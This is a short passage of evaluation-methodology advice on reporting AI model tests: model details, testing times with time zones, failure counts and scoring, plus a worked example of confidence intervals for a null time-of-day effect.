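An evaluator should report the exact model name, the provider, the settings, and the dates and hours of testing, including the time zone. The report should also give the number of questions, answers, and failed requests, and explain how the answers were scored. Publishing each answer with its timestamp would let other researchers pool studies that are too small to reveal a cycle on their own.

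A null result needs a margin of error. For example, an evaluator with 1,000 answers in each group might report that scores were 0.6 points lower in the afternoon than at night, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.2 points higher. A reader can then see that a three-point afternoon dip is still possible but a six-point dip is very unlikely.
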